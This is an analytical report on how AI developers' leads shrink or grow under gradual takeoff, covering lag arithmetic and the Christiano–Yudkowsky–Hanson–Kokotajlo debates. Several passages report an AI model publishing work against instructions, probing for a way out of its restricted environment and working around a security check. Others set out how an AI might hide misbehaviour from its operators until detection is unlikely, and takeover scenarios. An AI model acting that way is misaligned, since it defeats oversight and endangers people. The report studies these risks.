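# How AI leads erode when progress is gradual, and what that means for safety

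## What a lead is, and why takeoff speed matters to it

A small number of companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, train the world's most capable AI models. The best models at a given time make up the frontier. A developer whose best model is less capable than the leader's is a follower, and the gap between their best models is the leader's lead. Investors and governments watch leads for commercial and military reasons. People who worry about the dangers of very capable AI watch them because a large lead gives a developer time to stop and check its work, which it usually feels it can't do when rivals are about to pass it.

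### The single-leader argument

Developers need extra time to make a very capable system safe, because they have to test it, fix the problems they find, and sometimes wait. A developer that takes this time loses ground to rivals that don't. If a less careful rival reaches the same capability in the meantime, the dangerous system exists anyway and the delay has achieved little. So a single leader can be cautious only while no rival is about to overtake it. The leader's safety time is how long it can work on safety or wait before a less careful rival reaches the same capability.

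Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written a version of this reasoning into company policy. In an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. Roughly, a model is highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or if AI research by machines has doubled the pace of progress. The commitment lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a "significant lead", a term the appendix gives no number of months for. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too, but does not commit to doing so.

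Its stated reason is that a lone pause could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports another justification for the policy change. Under the old rules, a model that crossed a danger threshold could trigger very burdensome measures or a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic has an interest in rules that let it keep training. The argument against pausing alone also works only if the leading developer is more careful than its rivals, and every developer is likely to think that of itself.

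*Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a 2026 summary of a plan for a responsible AI company, makes these conditions explicit. The plan assumes a leader willing to make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, and competitors who will otherwise overtake it within 1 to 12 months. The company pauses when its AI systems are capable enough to take over AI research and safety work. The pause uses most of the lead but not all of it, because the systems that then take charge also need time to proceed safely, so an eight-month lead allows a pause of less than eight months. Greenblatt (2025) estimates in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* that strong international cooperation might allow about ten years for safety work and US government action one to three years, while a leading company on its own would have two to nine months.

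### Slow takeoff and continuous takeoff

Whether a lead of that size survives depends partly on how AI progress unfolds. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes "takeoff" as AI going from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration: a slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

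Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an economic test instead, and this report uses his definition of "slow takeoff". Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year it takes about 23 years. Christiano's slow takeoff is therefore extremely fast by the standards of economic history, and would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale. It is slow in the sense that AI transforms the economy over several years before the most powerful systems arrive.

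A takeoff is continuous if AI progress has no large discontinuities, however fast it is. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above its past trend, and measures its size by the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same gain. Computer chess, for example, made a jump worth a little over five years in 2007. Leads can be measured in the same unit, since a developer that makes a five-year jump while its rivals stay on the old trend immediately gains a five-year lead. AI Impacts found that jumps of more than ten years are rare across technologies, with about five verified cases. It adds that a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world, arguably requires a large jump. Kokotajlo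 (2019) disputes this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*.

People often confuse discontinuous progress with progress that is fast but continuous, and *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out to separate them. Some arithmetic in a reply to another post there, *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, shows how progress can be fast without being discontinuous. Suppose AI can replace human workers perfectly, so that world output is the sum of human and AI output, and human output is 1. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3 and the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was only 1/81. Total output therefore roughly doubled over four years before it first doubled in one, with ordinary human growth making up the small shortfall, so the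 takeoff just counts as slow.

Now suppose AI output grows tenfold every year. World output first doubles within a single year when AI output rises from 0.125 to 1.25. Over the four years before that, AI had added only an eighth to world output, so this takeoff fails Christiano's test even though the growth curve has no jump.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a long-standing critic of the gradual picture, expects economic output to keep growing at about 5% a year until the world ends abruptly (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He thinks regulation would limit the economic effect of early systems. An AI that can drive cars would still need permission to use the roads, and faster vaccine design would help little when approval causes most of the delay. If he is right, economic statistics would give poor warning of a takeoff. This matters less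 for the study of leads, which we can measure by comparing the capabilities of developers' models, whatever happens to output.

Progress may also be gradual only at first. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of research notes, considers a case where progress is gradual until AI is somewhat below human-level general intelligence, then becomes very fast past some threshold. It also offers a guess at why Christiano would still not expect one developer to end up in control. The runners-up would have AI almost as capable as the winner's, so they could fight back somewhat effectively. They would also soon reach the winner's current level, though by then the winner would have advanced further.

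### Time, capability and the two gaps

That guess contains two different measures of a lead. A graph can show both, with time along the bottom, capability up the side, and a rising line for each developer. The vertical distance between the lines is the lead in capability, in whatever points the scale uses, and the horizontal distance is the lead in time.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) names two ways to read the horizontal distance. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the capability that the leader has now. Most published figures are backward-looking, because both dates are in the past. A forward-looking figure is a forecast that depends on assumptions about the follower's future chips, staff and methods. The two gaps can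 differ a good deal. For Chinese models in July 2026, scaling01 estimated a backward-looking gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months and a forward-looking gap of nearly nine months, counted from the release of the best American model.

Safety time depends on the forward-looking gap, which is how long a rival will take to reach the leader's current level if the leader stops today. This gap equals the backward-looking gap that an observer will measure on the day the rival arrives. If the lag holds steady, it also equals today's backward-looking gap, the more familiar figure. If followers are gaining, that familiar figure overstates the leader's safety time, and if they are losing ground, it understates it.

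### How a time lag grows or shrinks

Write A(t) for the leader's capability at time t, B(t) for the follower's, and L for the backward-looking gap, or lag. By definition the follower's capability now is the leader's capability a time L ago:

B(t) = A(t − L)

Differentiate both sides with respect to time. L can itself change, so the chain rule adds a factor on the right:

B′(t) = A′(t − L) × (1 − L′)

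Rearranging gives the rate at which the lag changes:

L′ = 1 − B′(t) / A′(t − L)

Here B′(t) is the follower's speed now, and A′(t − L) is the leader's speed when it was at the level the follower has just reached. If the two speeds match, the lag stays constant. If the follower stands still, the lag grows by a month every month. The lag shrinks only if the follower is moving faster than the leader was at the same level. The leader's present speed is not in the formula.

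If a leader passed through some range of capability at 15 points a year and a follower now passes through it at 18, the formula gives L′ = 1 − 18/15 = −0.2. The lag shrinks by a fifth of a month every month, or 2.4 months in a year, so an eight-month lag becomes 5.6 months after a year. Simple arithmetic gives the same result, because the follower gains 18 points in 12 months and the leader took 14.4 months to gain the same 18. These speeds are realistic on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for general capability that the research group Epoch AI fits across many benchmarks. On that scale, scaling01 estimates 13.8 points a year for the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 14.3 for OpenAI, 16.2 for China's Z.ai and 25 for Anthropic, or 18.1 for Anthropic without its strongest model.

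Suppose the leader has long gained 15 points a year and speeds up to 25 today. The follower is eight months behind and continues to gain 18 points a year.

| Months from today | Lead in capability | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 points | 8.0 months |
| 6.7 | 13.9 points | 6.7 months |
| 12 | 17 points | 8.2 months |

The leader's capability advantage grows from the day it speeds up. The backward-looking gap, which is measured in time, still shrinks for 6.7 months because the follower is covering ground that the leader crossed at its old, slower speed. That gap starts to grow once the follower reaches the level at which the leader sped up. Someone who tracked only the backward-looking gap would therefore believe for half a year that the follower was catching up. Tracking only the capability gap would lead someone to miss that, on the day the leader sped up, the follower was 6.7 months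 from the leader's level at that time.

Another advantage of measuring a lead in time is that the result doesn't depend on how the capability scale is stretched or squeezed. The formula compares two speeds at the same level of capability, so rescaling changes both by the same factor and doesn't change the lag. If a lead is measured in points instead, ten points near the top of an index may represent much more real ability than ten near the bottom. Time lags still depend on which abilities are tested, since a follower can catch up in coding and remain months behind in mathematics.

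The follower has an advantage because it reaches the same level later than the leader did. It can buy better chips and use better AI assistants, and it already knows that this level can be reached. As scaling01 notes, followers can also see from the frontier the general direction in which to improve. But the leader often had more money, staff and computing power when it passed the same point.

Several channels raise the follower's speed:

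- Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, so that the follower copies skills it did not have to develop for itself.
- Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, give every developer a common starting point.
- Thieves who obtain a leader's secret weights can hand a follower the finished model, which cuts the lag in a single step.
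- Researchers who change employers take methods with them, and published work spreads ideas more widely still. Economists call such a gain a spillover when others do not pay its full cost.
- Compute, the processing power used to train, test and run models, is for sale, and export controls are an attempt to limit who can buy it.
- AI systems that help with AI research speed up followers as well as leaders, though the leader usually has the best ones first.

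### What a month of lead is worth

The capability gap between two developers can grow even when the time lag between them stays constant, because the gap equals the lag multiplied by the leader's recent rate of improvement. An eight-month lag is a gap of 10 points if both developers improve at 15 points a year, and 20 points if both improve at 30.

A slow takeoff can make a developer's lead harder to keep because rivals have more time to catch up. In a takeoff that lasts a few weeks, a leader eight months ahead could pass through every stage before its nearest rival began, even if progress was continuous. A four-year doubling of the world economy, by contrast, is six times as long as that lead. Unless its lag grows, the follower reaches each stage eight months after the leader, and has time to distil, hire and buy chips. The extra time is also useful for safety. According to *Yudkowsky Contra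 Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten essay, a slow takeoff would leave time to test slightly-below-human systems and bring governments in, though the process would be muddled and hard to control.

The speed of progress also determines how far a leader falls behind if it misjudges its lead. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether it has the kind of lead its promise requires. A leader that stays paused until a rival is two months ahead will be 2.5 points behind if the rival is improving by 15 points a year, and 5 points behind if the rival is improving by 30.

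## The case that gradual progress favours many developers

Paul Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson both expect the best AI system at any time to be only slightly better than several others, so they think no developer will get far enough ahead to dominate. Some who agree add that having several close competitors is also safer, because people can learn from weak systems before they have to deal with strong ones. This claim needs extra assumptions, and someone can accept that leads will be short and still expect things to go badly.

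### Slightly worse systems come first

Christiano made this argument in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", which he and Yudkowsky discussed passage by passage in 2021. People can usually build a worse version of something before a good one, so someone will probably have a slightly less intelligent AI before anyone has an extremely intelligent one. Christiano thinks the less intelligent system would bring almost as much economic growth and military power. Whoever builds the better system would therefore already have competitors who are nearly as capable.

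Suppose a developer can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much for an AI that would merely transform the world, since it would earn six months of absurd profits. A large gap between one system and the next is an opportunity to make money, so investors should tend to fill it.

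Christiano similarly argues against a sudden jump, saying that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Critics often point to chimpanzees, which have brains much like ours but almost none of our influence on the world. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimps for usefulness, whereas developers will try to make every system as useful as they can.

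Yudkowsky answers that having most of the ingredients doesn't necessarily produce most of the result. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, added little to existing AI technology and still broke the trend in Go. But these examples concern what came before a breakthrough, while the length of a lead depends on how soon others match the breakthrough afterwards.

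Christiano's argument has another weakness. It implies that somebody will build each of the weaker systems, but the same company could build them all. Investors who want to fund a slightly worse system six months early may well give their money to the developer that is already ahead. Gradual progress leads to many developers only if knowledge spreads.

### Many small innovations, widely shared

Hanson has argued since at least 2008 that AI progress does spread among developers. In a blog debate that year, he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a single AI could go from unnoticed to able to take over the world within weeks. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's description of how this is supposed to happen, in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big innovation in software architecture and applies it to its own system.

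Robin Hanson doubts that any one innovation would make AI far more capable. He argues that a capable AI, like a cell or an economy, would need a huge amount of accumulated content as well as a good design. Loners who start from scratch therefore rarely beat groups that share standards and build on each other's improvements. Leaks and shared sources would further limit inequality between developers. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he adds that organisms and industries progress through many small improvements, and asks for examples of big, lumpy innovations that made a large difference to performance.

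A recent case fits this picture. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that found a better training method during a public contest to train small language models in as few steps as possible. The model published its method against instructions. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. Those records cut the number of steps from 3,030 to 2,890, with no single improvement larger than 60 steps. However, the contest is small and its entries are public, and a company can guard its main training methods much more closely.

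Yudkowsky replied in 2008 that AI systems would differ too much in design to exchange what they had learned. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the debate, sides with Yudkowsky on this, because developers mostly retrained their systems from scratch. It leans towards Hanson on the importance of human content, because the most exciting systems relied heavily on imitating human experts. Distillation has since weakened Yudkowsky's point, because it works even between models with different designs.

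Hanson's *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* also describes recent machine learning systems as close in ability and gradually improving. Kokotajlo, replying to Christiano, argues that a lead can become decisive even under these conditions.

### How often technologies jump

The history of technology gives some idea of how often one project leaps ahead of everyone else. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends. Ten events each brought more than a century of progress at once, measured at the previous rate. Five more clearly brought between ten and a hundred years' worth. AI Impacts had earlier verified only about five jumps of more than ten years.

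Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic case. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from having, weight for weight, roughly half the power of TNT to having twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power.

On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance per year, or about 1% per decade, of a jump worth a century of progress at the previous rate. Even that is probably too high for an ordinary technology, because AI Impacts chose trends that people suspected contained jumps. But the large jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in the survey, and Grace concluded that they were more common than expected. The two AI trends had no substantial jump. AI Impacts sees no convincing reason to put the chance of a large jump in AI above the very low base rate, though it calls the question open.

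The survey's measure of discontinuity is very coarse for studying leads. A jump worth two years of progress would not count as a discontinuity, yet it would turn an eight-month lead into a 32-month one. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was a few years ahead of its trend. AI Impacts reasonably considers that not a great discontinuity, but a few years would be an enormous lead for an AI developer today.

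A jump can also start a period of fast progress for the whole field, and the discoverer then keeps the lead only by being the quickest to build on the discovery. Of the 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, 14 had such a change at the same time as a jump. In 1987 a new ceramic superconductor worked at over 90 kelvin, when theory had seemed to rule out anything above about 30. By the next year researchers had reached about 125 kelvin with related materials.

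### From many developers to safer AI

OpenAI has made the safety claim central to its policy. It writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, to arrive in a single discontinuous moment. On that view, the only way to prepare was to practise by treating weak systems with great caution, so OpenAI at first held back its early language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems and concludes that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, an approach it calls "iterative deployment".

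OpenAI sells access to its models, so it has an interest in believing that deployment helps safety. The commentary *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes an earlier version of the statement, which described the old caution as "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power, where the current version says "outsized".

Hanson, who has no product to sell, reaches a similar conclusion. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes the argument that efforts at control work best when people have experience with real systems in use. Someone in 1500, for example, could have done little to work out how to control twentieth-century organisations and weapons. According to *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, Hanson also expects concrete signs of trouble to appear before it is too late, so he sees little reason to spend heavily on the problem now.

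*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* tries to state the strongest version of the case, partly to understand OpenAI's thinking. It argues that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one, and more likely if AGI comes soon. It also argues that time during takeoff is more valuable than time beforehand, presumably because researchers can then study systems that resemble the dangerous ones. If all this is right, developers should accept less time before takeoff in return for more time during it. This goes much further than saying that developers should learn from each system as it comes, because it gives them a safety reason to hurry.

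So far none of this requires more than one developer, since a single company could improve a series of systems on its own. The argument for many developers is that they find more faults. Suppose each developer has a 20% chance of finding a particular fault. If five search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Users and outside researchers raise that chance further. If all five developers run the same tests, however, the chance stays close to 20%. The same arithmetic applies to accidents. If each developer has a 20% chance of making some serious mistake, the chance that at least one does is also about 67%.

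Supporters of open-weight models go further, arguing that many more people can look for faults when anyone can download a model, examine its internal workings, attack it, and publish the results without the developer's permission. But once someone finds a fault, nobody can recall the model. OpenAI is cautious about open weights because malicious users can modify a model after its release, for instance by training it further.

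### What the safety argument assumes

For the field to become safer in this way, four things have to be true:

- Early failures resemble later ones closely enough that fixing them teaches developers something useful.
- Somebody notices the failures while they are still survivable.
- Whoever notices them tells the other developers.
- Competition leaves developers enough time to act.

OpenAI itself is not certain that later models will fail in the same ways as earlier ones. It describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and expects it may have to limit some future models to trusted users or controlled settings.

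The model from the training contest shows how mixed the evidence is. OpenAI designed it to work alone for very long periods and gave some staff monitored access. Earlier models had stopped when they reached the limits of their restricted environment, but this one often kept looking for a way out. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model further, and added a monitor that reviews a whole course of action and can interrupt it. It then restored limited access and has seen no serious breach since.

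This supports the idea that people can notice failures and fix them. It also shows that a new ability can bring a fault that was barely visible in earlier models. Having many developers in the field did not help find the problem, because outsiders did not have the model. OpenAI found it by watching its own staff use the model, which a single leader could also do.

Reporting is mostly voluntary. OpenAI published its account partly to help other developers prepare. But a developer that reveals a failure may lose customers, and it spares its rivals the work of finding the same failure. Commercial pressure therefore encourages developers to share good news about their models more readily than bad news.

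Whether developers have time to act depends on how much they would lose by delaying. In the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate, Hanson proposed a form of liability in which developers must show that they can pay for any harm their AI does, perhaps through insurance. Fear of those payments would make them or their insurers test for dangers and slow down when necessary. This could work well for ordinary accidents, but it works much less well for a catastrophe too large for any insurer to cover, or where the law does not impose such a duty.

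*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes?* concludes that a slow takeoff is more likely to go well overall, but is not clearly safer in every respect. In a slow takeoff, AI would already have caused massive economic and probably social change by the time the worst dangers arrived, so governments would have to respond to warnings of those dangers during that upheaval. AI Impacts' *Will AI see sudden progress?* likewise suggests that someone could take over the world without a sudden jump in technology, though this seems less likely than a takeover with one.

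### Faults that give no early warning

The main objection is that an AI's behaviour could change suddenly even if progress is continuous. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It does nothing wrong, to avoid being caught. A slightly better AI that can hide everything misbehaves at once.

A little algebra shows why. Say the AI gains G if a forbidden act succeeds and loses C if its operators catch it, and let p be the chance that they do. The act is worth trying only if

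(1 − p) × G > p × C, or p < G / (G + C)

If getting caught is 19 times as bad for the AI as succeeding is good, the AI acts only when p, its chance of being caught, is below 5%. As it gets better at hiding, p might fall from 50% to 20% and then to 6%, and its operators would see perfect behaviour throughout. The AI would then act when p reached 4%, so its good record up to that point would be almost no evidence of what it would do next.

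Other faults may have thresholds too. Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each round of neutrons sets off the next. If each round is 0.999 times the size of the last, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its starting size after 10,000 rounds, whereas at 1.001 times it grows about 22,000-fold. A developer that carefully studied a system just below the threshold might not expect anything like the behaviour of one just above it.

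Grace describes a similar pattern in the history of flight. Early aeroplanes were about as fast as ocean liners, but they could not cross the Atlantic until their range reached roughly 1,600 miles. By the time one crossed in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner, so the speed record for crossing the ocean jumped.

That history also suggests a reply. Intercontinental missiles caused another such jump in 1957, and Grace points out that someone who had followed the steady improvement of rockets could plausibly have predicted it. Similarly, developers can measure a model's ability to hide its actions or to do AI research without waiting for it to misuse either ability. OpenAI says it looks for chances to observe dangerous behaviour in secure settings before it appears in the real world.

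The algebra also assumes that the AI knows p. A system that is only fairly good at hiding may well misjudge its chances, and if enough people use it, some copies will act too early and get caught. In one case, OpenAI's long-running model deliberately worked around a security check and openly described what it was doing, both to the user and in its reasoning. Hanson, in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), thinks it quite unlikely that owners who heavily test and monitor a profitable, powerful AI would fail to notice a radical change in its goals.

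I find the reply persuasive for systems that are still bad at deception.

This argument is weaker if a system can recognise a test and hold back, because then the measurements are misleading too. Yudkowsky also doubts that people would read the early signs correctly. When a weak AI starts to avoid actions that its operators would recognise as bad, they will probably be pleased with its behaviour. If they are alarmed and stop, Yudkowsky expects another developer to carry on, and a crowded field has more developers who might do so.

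## The case that a lead can last or grow without a sudden jump

Even if each AI system is only slightly better than the one before it, one developer could still end up far more powerful than the rest. This could happen if it keeps enough of its discoveries secret, or if progress becomes so fast that a few months' lead amounts to an enormous difference in ability.

### What makes a lead decisive

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to take over the world, whether or not the holder uses it. A project that used it could form what he calls a singleton, a world with one decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a democracy or a tyranny.

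How much technology a decisive strategic advantage takes depends on what everyone else has. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that something that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, since whoever holds the advantage might have to be safe from any attack. According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, people who want the United States to race for advanced AI rarely use Bostrom's term, but some express a similar idea. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts in *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage.

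Bostrom estimates the chance of such an advantage by comparing the length of a takeoff with the usual gap between rival projects. In six technology races between the superpowers, the gap ranged from about one month for human spaceflight to five years for missiles carrying several independently targeted warheads. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States. Bostrom therefore expects several projects to go through takeoff together if it lasts decades, but probably not if it lasts days or weeks. *The polarity problem* similarly predicts that a single AI will dominate if it gains power quickly compared with the time until the next AI appears.

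Two projects can also go through takeoff at the same time and end up far apart in capability. Bostrom imagines an AI that takes nine months to go from human level to doing most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A leader with a six-month head start finishes in month 12. The follower is then six months into the process, and needs another three before it does most of the work of improving itself and its progress speeds up. The lead is still six months, but the leader is now superintelligent while the follower is not far above human level.

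Bostrom also suggests that copying may get harder as the gap widens, because a distant follower may not understand the leader's latest methods or have the equipment to use them. Similarly, a cyclist who drops too far behind another loses shelter from the wind. In a later talk, Bostrom (2017) guessed that the leader would be a couple of years ahead if developers shared little and a few months ahead if they shared a lot. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models lagged by about five months, which is closer to the second guess.

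### An edge in one dangerous skill

In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff* (Sotala, 2016), Kaj Sotala argues that discussions of takeoff speed are often too broad. He asks instead which skills an AI would need to take over, and how good it would have to be at each. These distinctions wouldn't matter in a very fast takeoff, because the AI would become better than people at everything. But an AI that was only moderately good at most things might still win if its ability to attack in one area exceeded humanity's ability to defend.

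Sotala's example is an AI that is very good at biological warfare and reasonably good at logistics and manufacturing. It spreads deadly diseases, then uses factories it bought legally to build its own infrastructure. He quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who says attackers usually benefit from new technology before defenders do, because they adapt faster and aren't slowed down by laws or bureaucracy. Schneier adds that society still wins most of the time, because attackers can't do enough damage.

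The AI must also be able to manage without the people it attacks. An AI that relied on human-run power stations would destroy itself along with its enemies, though it might take that risk if it expected humans to shut it down anyway. The AI's goals matter too, because one that cared about the happiness of people alive today would need a less destructive plan, and so probably greater ability, than one that cared only about calculating digits of pi.

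If Sotala is right, a lead on a general capability index may be a poor guide to danger. A developer three months ahead overall could be the first to cross an important threshold in one area, and three months might be long enough to use the new capability. But if attacking is that easy, the followers will cross the same threshold soon after. A commenter on Kokotajlo's 2019 essay noted that several AIs could each have a decisive advantage at once, much as the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other.

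### Thirty years of progress in three

Kokotajlo tried to show that one project could get far enough ahead even if Christiano was right about gradual progress. He started from Christiano's remark that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo first looked at how large a military lead a country would need to conquer the world. He used chess ratings, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time, and guessed that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and an aeroplane could shoot down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition. Kokotajlo admits that he is no historian, but he concludes that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world several times in the past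 300 years.

The same advantage takes 3 years to build up if progress is 10 times faster, and less than four months if it is 100 times faster. Leads of that length are common in technology.

Kokotajlo used a toy model to explain how one project could keep such a lead when the rest of the world does far more research. Each project in the model either publishes its innovations for everyone to use or hoards them for itself. Suppose there are 1,000 public innovations, the leader has 60 of its own, and each of nine rivals has 50. The rivals have 450 private innovations between them, but each can use only 1,050 in total, while the leader can use 1,060. The leader therefore doesn't need to out-innovate the rest of the world combined. If projects with more innovations also make new ones faster, the leader's advantage grows.

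Leaks and spying reduce the stock of discoveries that a leading project keeps secret, but Kokotajlo expected them to increase only a little during takeoff, because people would still work in much the same companies and governments. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still didn't have a bomb until four years after the United States. He also doubted that lack of money would force a leader to sell its discoveries. DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year at the time, and its parent company kept funding it.

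Kokotajlo put the chance that one project would gain a decisive advantage in a gradual takeoff at 30% or more. In the scenario he found plausible, the leading companies stop publishing, and the leader's one-year advantage shrinks to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but if progress is 10 to 100 times faster than it was then, they equal only 5 to 50 years. Six months reaches his 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times faster.

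### The mistake about ideas and time

Kokotajlo later found a more serious problem. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (Kokotajlo, 2021), he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. The toy model shows that a leader can have more and more ideas that its rivals lack, but not that the rivals need longer and longer to catch up.

Kokotajlo compares two projects that hoard everything to identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

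The leader does much worse if most ideas are public. Suppose it is 300 ideas ahead and everyone gains 100 a year, so its lead is three years. If progress then speeds up tenfold, the leader gains 1,000 ideas a year, of which 900 are public, and the follower gains the same 900 plus 80 of its own. The leader's advantage grows by 20 ideas a year, but the follower now needs less than four months to gain 300 ideas. Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

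In the comments on the review, a reader suggested that leaks and spying might not speed up as much as technology, since they depend heavily on how people and institutions behave. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but did not know whether it would help enough.

In a simple example, everyone gains 80 public innovations a year, and the leader makes another 20 in private. The follower does no research of its own, but learns each private innovation 12 months after the leader makes it. The leader therefore always has 20 innovations that the follower lacks. Since both gain 100 a year, the leader is ahead by a fifth of a year, or 2.4 months.

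| | Innovations only the leader has | Lead in time | Time to make that much progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 20 | 2.4 months | 2.4 months |
| Progress 10 times faster, leaks unchanged | 200 | 2.4 months | 2 years |
| Progress and leaks both 10 times faster | 20 | About a week | 2.4 months |

If secrets still last 12 months, the leader's technological advantage becomes ten times as large. If they last only 1.2 months, the advantage is no larger than before, and the leader has about a week to use it.

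Even if leaks continue as before, the leader needs a year to build up its 200 private innovations. On the day progress speeds up, it has only 20, and the follower could match the leader's current level in about nine days. Six months later, the leader has 110.

Once the hoard has built up, its value in years of old-pace progress is:

private share of innovations × years they stay secret × speed-up

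For the table's second row, the formula gives 0.2 × 1 × 10 = 2 years, far below Kokotajlo's 30. His review still suggests that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. If the company kept all that research private, the formula would give 30 years with a hundredfold speed-up and one year of secrecy. To reach 30 years with a tenfold speed-up, it would have to keep its secrets for ten years. The formula somewhat understates the advantage because it ignores any extra speed the leader gains from its private innovations.

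Some leaks will probably speed up more than others. Better AI should make distillation faster because it is a technical process, but a researcher who changes employers still has to negotiate a contract and perhaps move house. Stolen code also takes time to understand, and one commenter doubted that a slower team could learn to use it as skilfully as its owners within 0.3 years.

### Armies without supplies

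Commenters on the original essay also questioned its military history. One argued that the German army of 1939 would soon have stopped moving if sent back to 1910, because it had no great reserves of fuel or ammunition and the factories and trade of 1910 could not have supplied what it needed. Kokotajlo replied that it would conquer western Europe first and then use the industry there, but the commenter expected the tanks to run out of fuel.

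This is a good objection to the claim about Germany, but it applies less clearly to AI because a leading developer's suppliers exist in the present. However, an AI company that tried to seize power would still need electricity and replacement chips from people who might refuse to provide them.

Another commenter pointed out that Kokotajlo took his 30-year figure from large countries, which were already a sizeable part of the world. An AI project that spends a billion dollars a year is only about 1/100,000 of the world economy and would have to double about 17 times to match it. A lead that was enough for a great power might therefore not be nearly enough for a company.

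Kokotajlo answered with the Spanish conquest of Mexico, where Hernán Cortés started with a few hundred men and ruled the country within three years. But readers discussing the same example in the comments on Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 7* (2014) had already noted that European diseases killed many of the Spaniards' enemies and that large numbers of local rebels joined the Spaniards. Kokotajlo thinks an AI could find human allies too. That is plausible, but then the conquest is better evidence about politics and luck than about how many years of technological progress an attacker needs.

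### Hoarding or selling

Christiano mainly objected that a company hoarding its technology gives up the money it could earn by letting others use it. It then has less to spend on research and compute, so it falls behind competitors that trade. In a guest contribution to Grace's guide, he had already argued that new technologies usually spread because they are worth more when more people use them. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world.

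Kokotajlo replied that investors or a rich parent company can support a project for several years without sales. This is less convincing if AI is making the whole economy grow very fast, because a backer who can afford the leading project one year may be poor compared with its competitors' backers a few years later. Kokotajlo conceded this but suggested that a government could avoid the problem by taxing the growing economy and giving the money to one secretive project. Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, which left them disagreeing mostly about companies.

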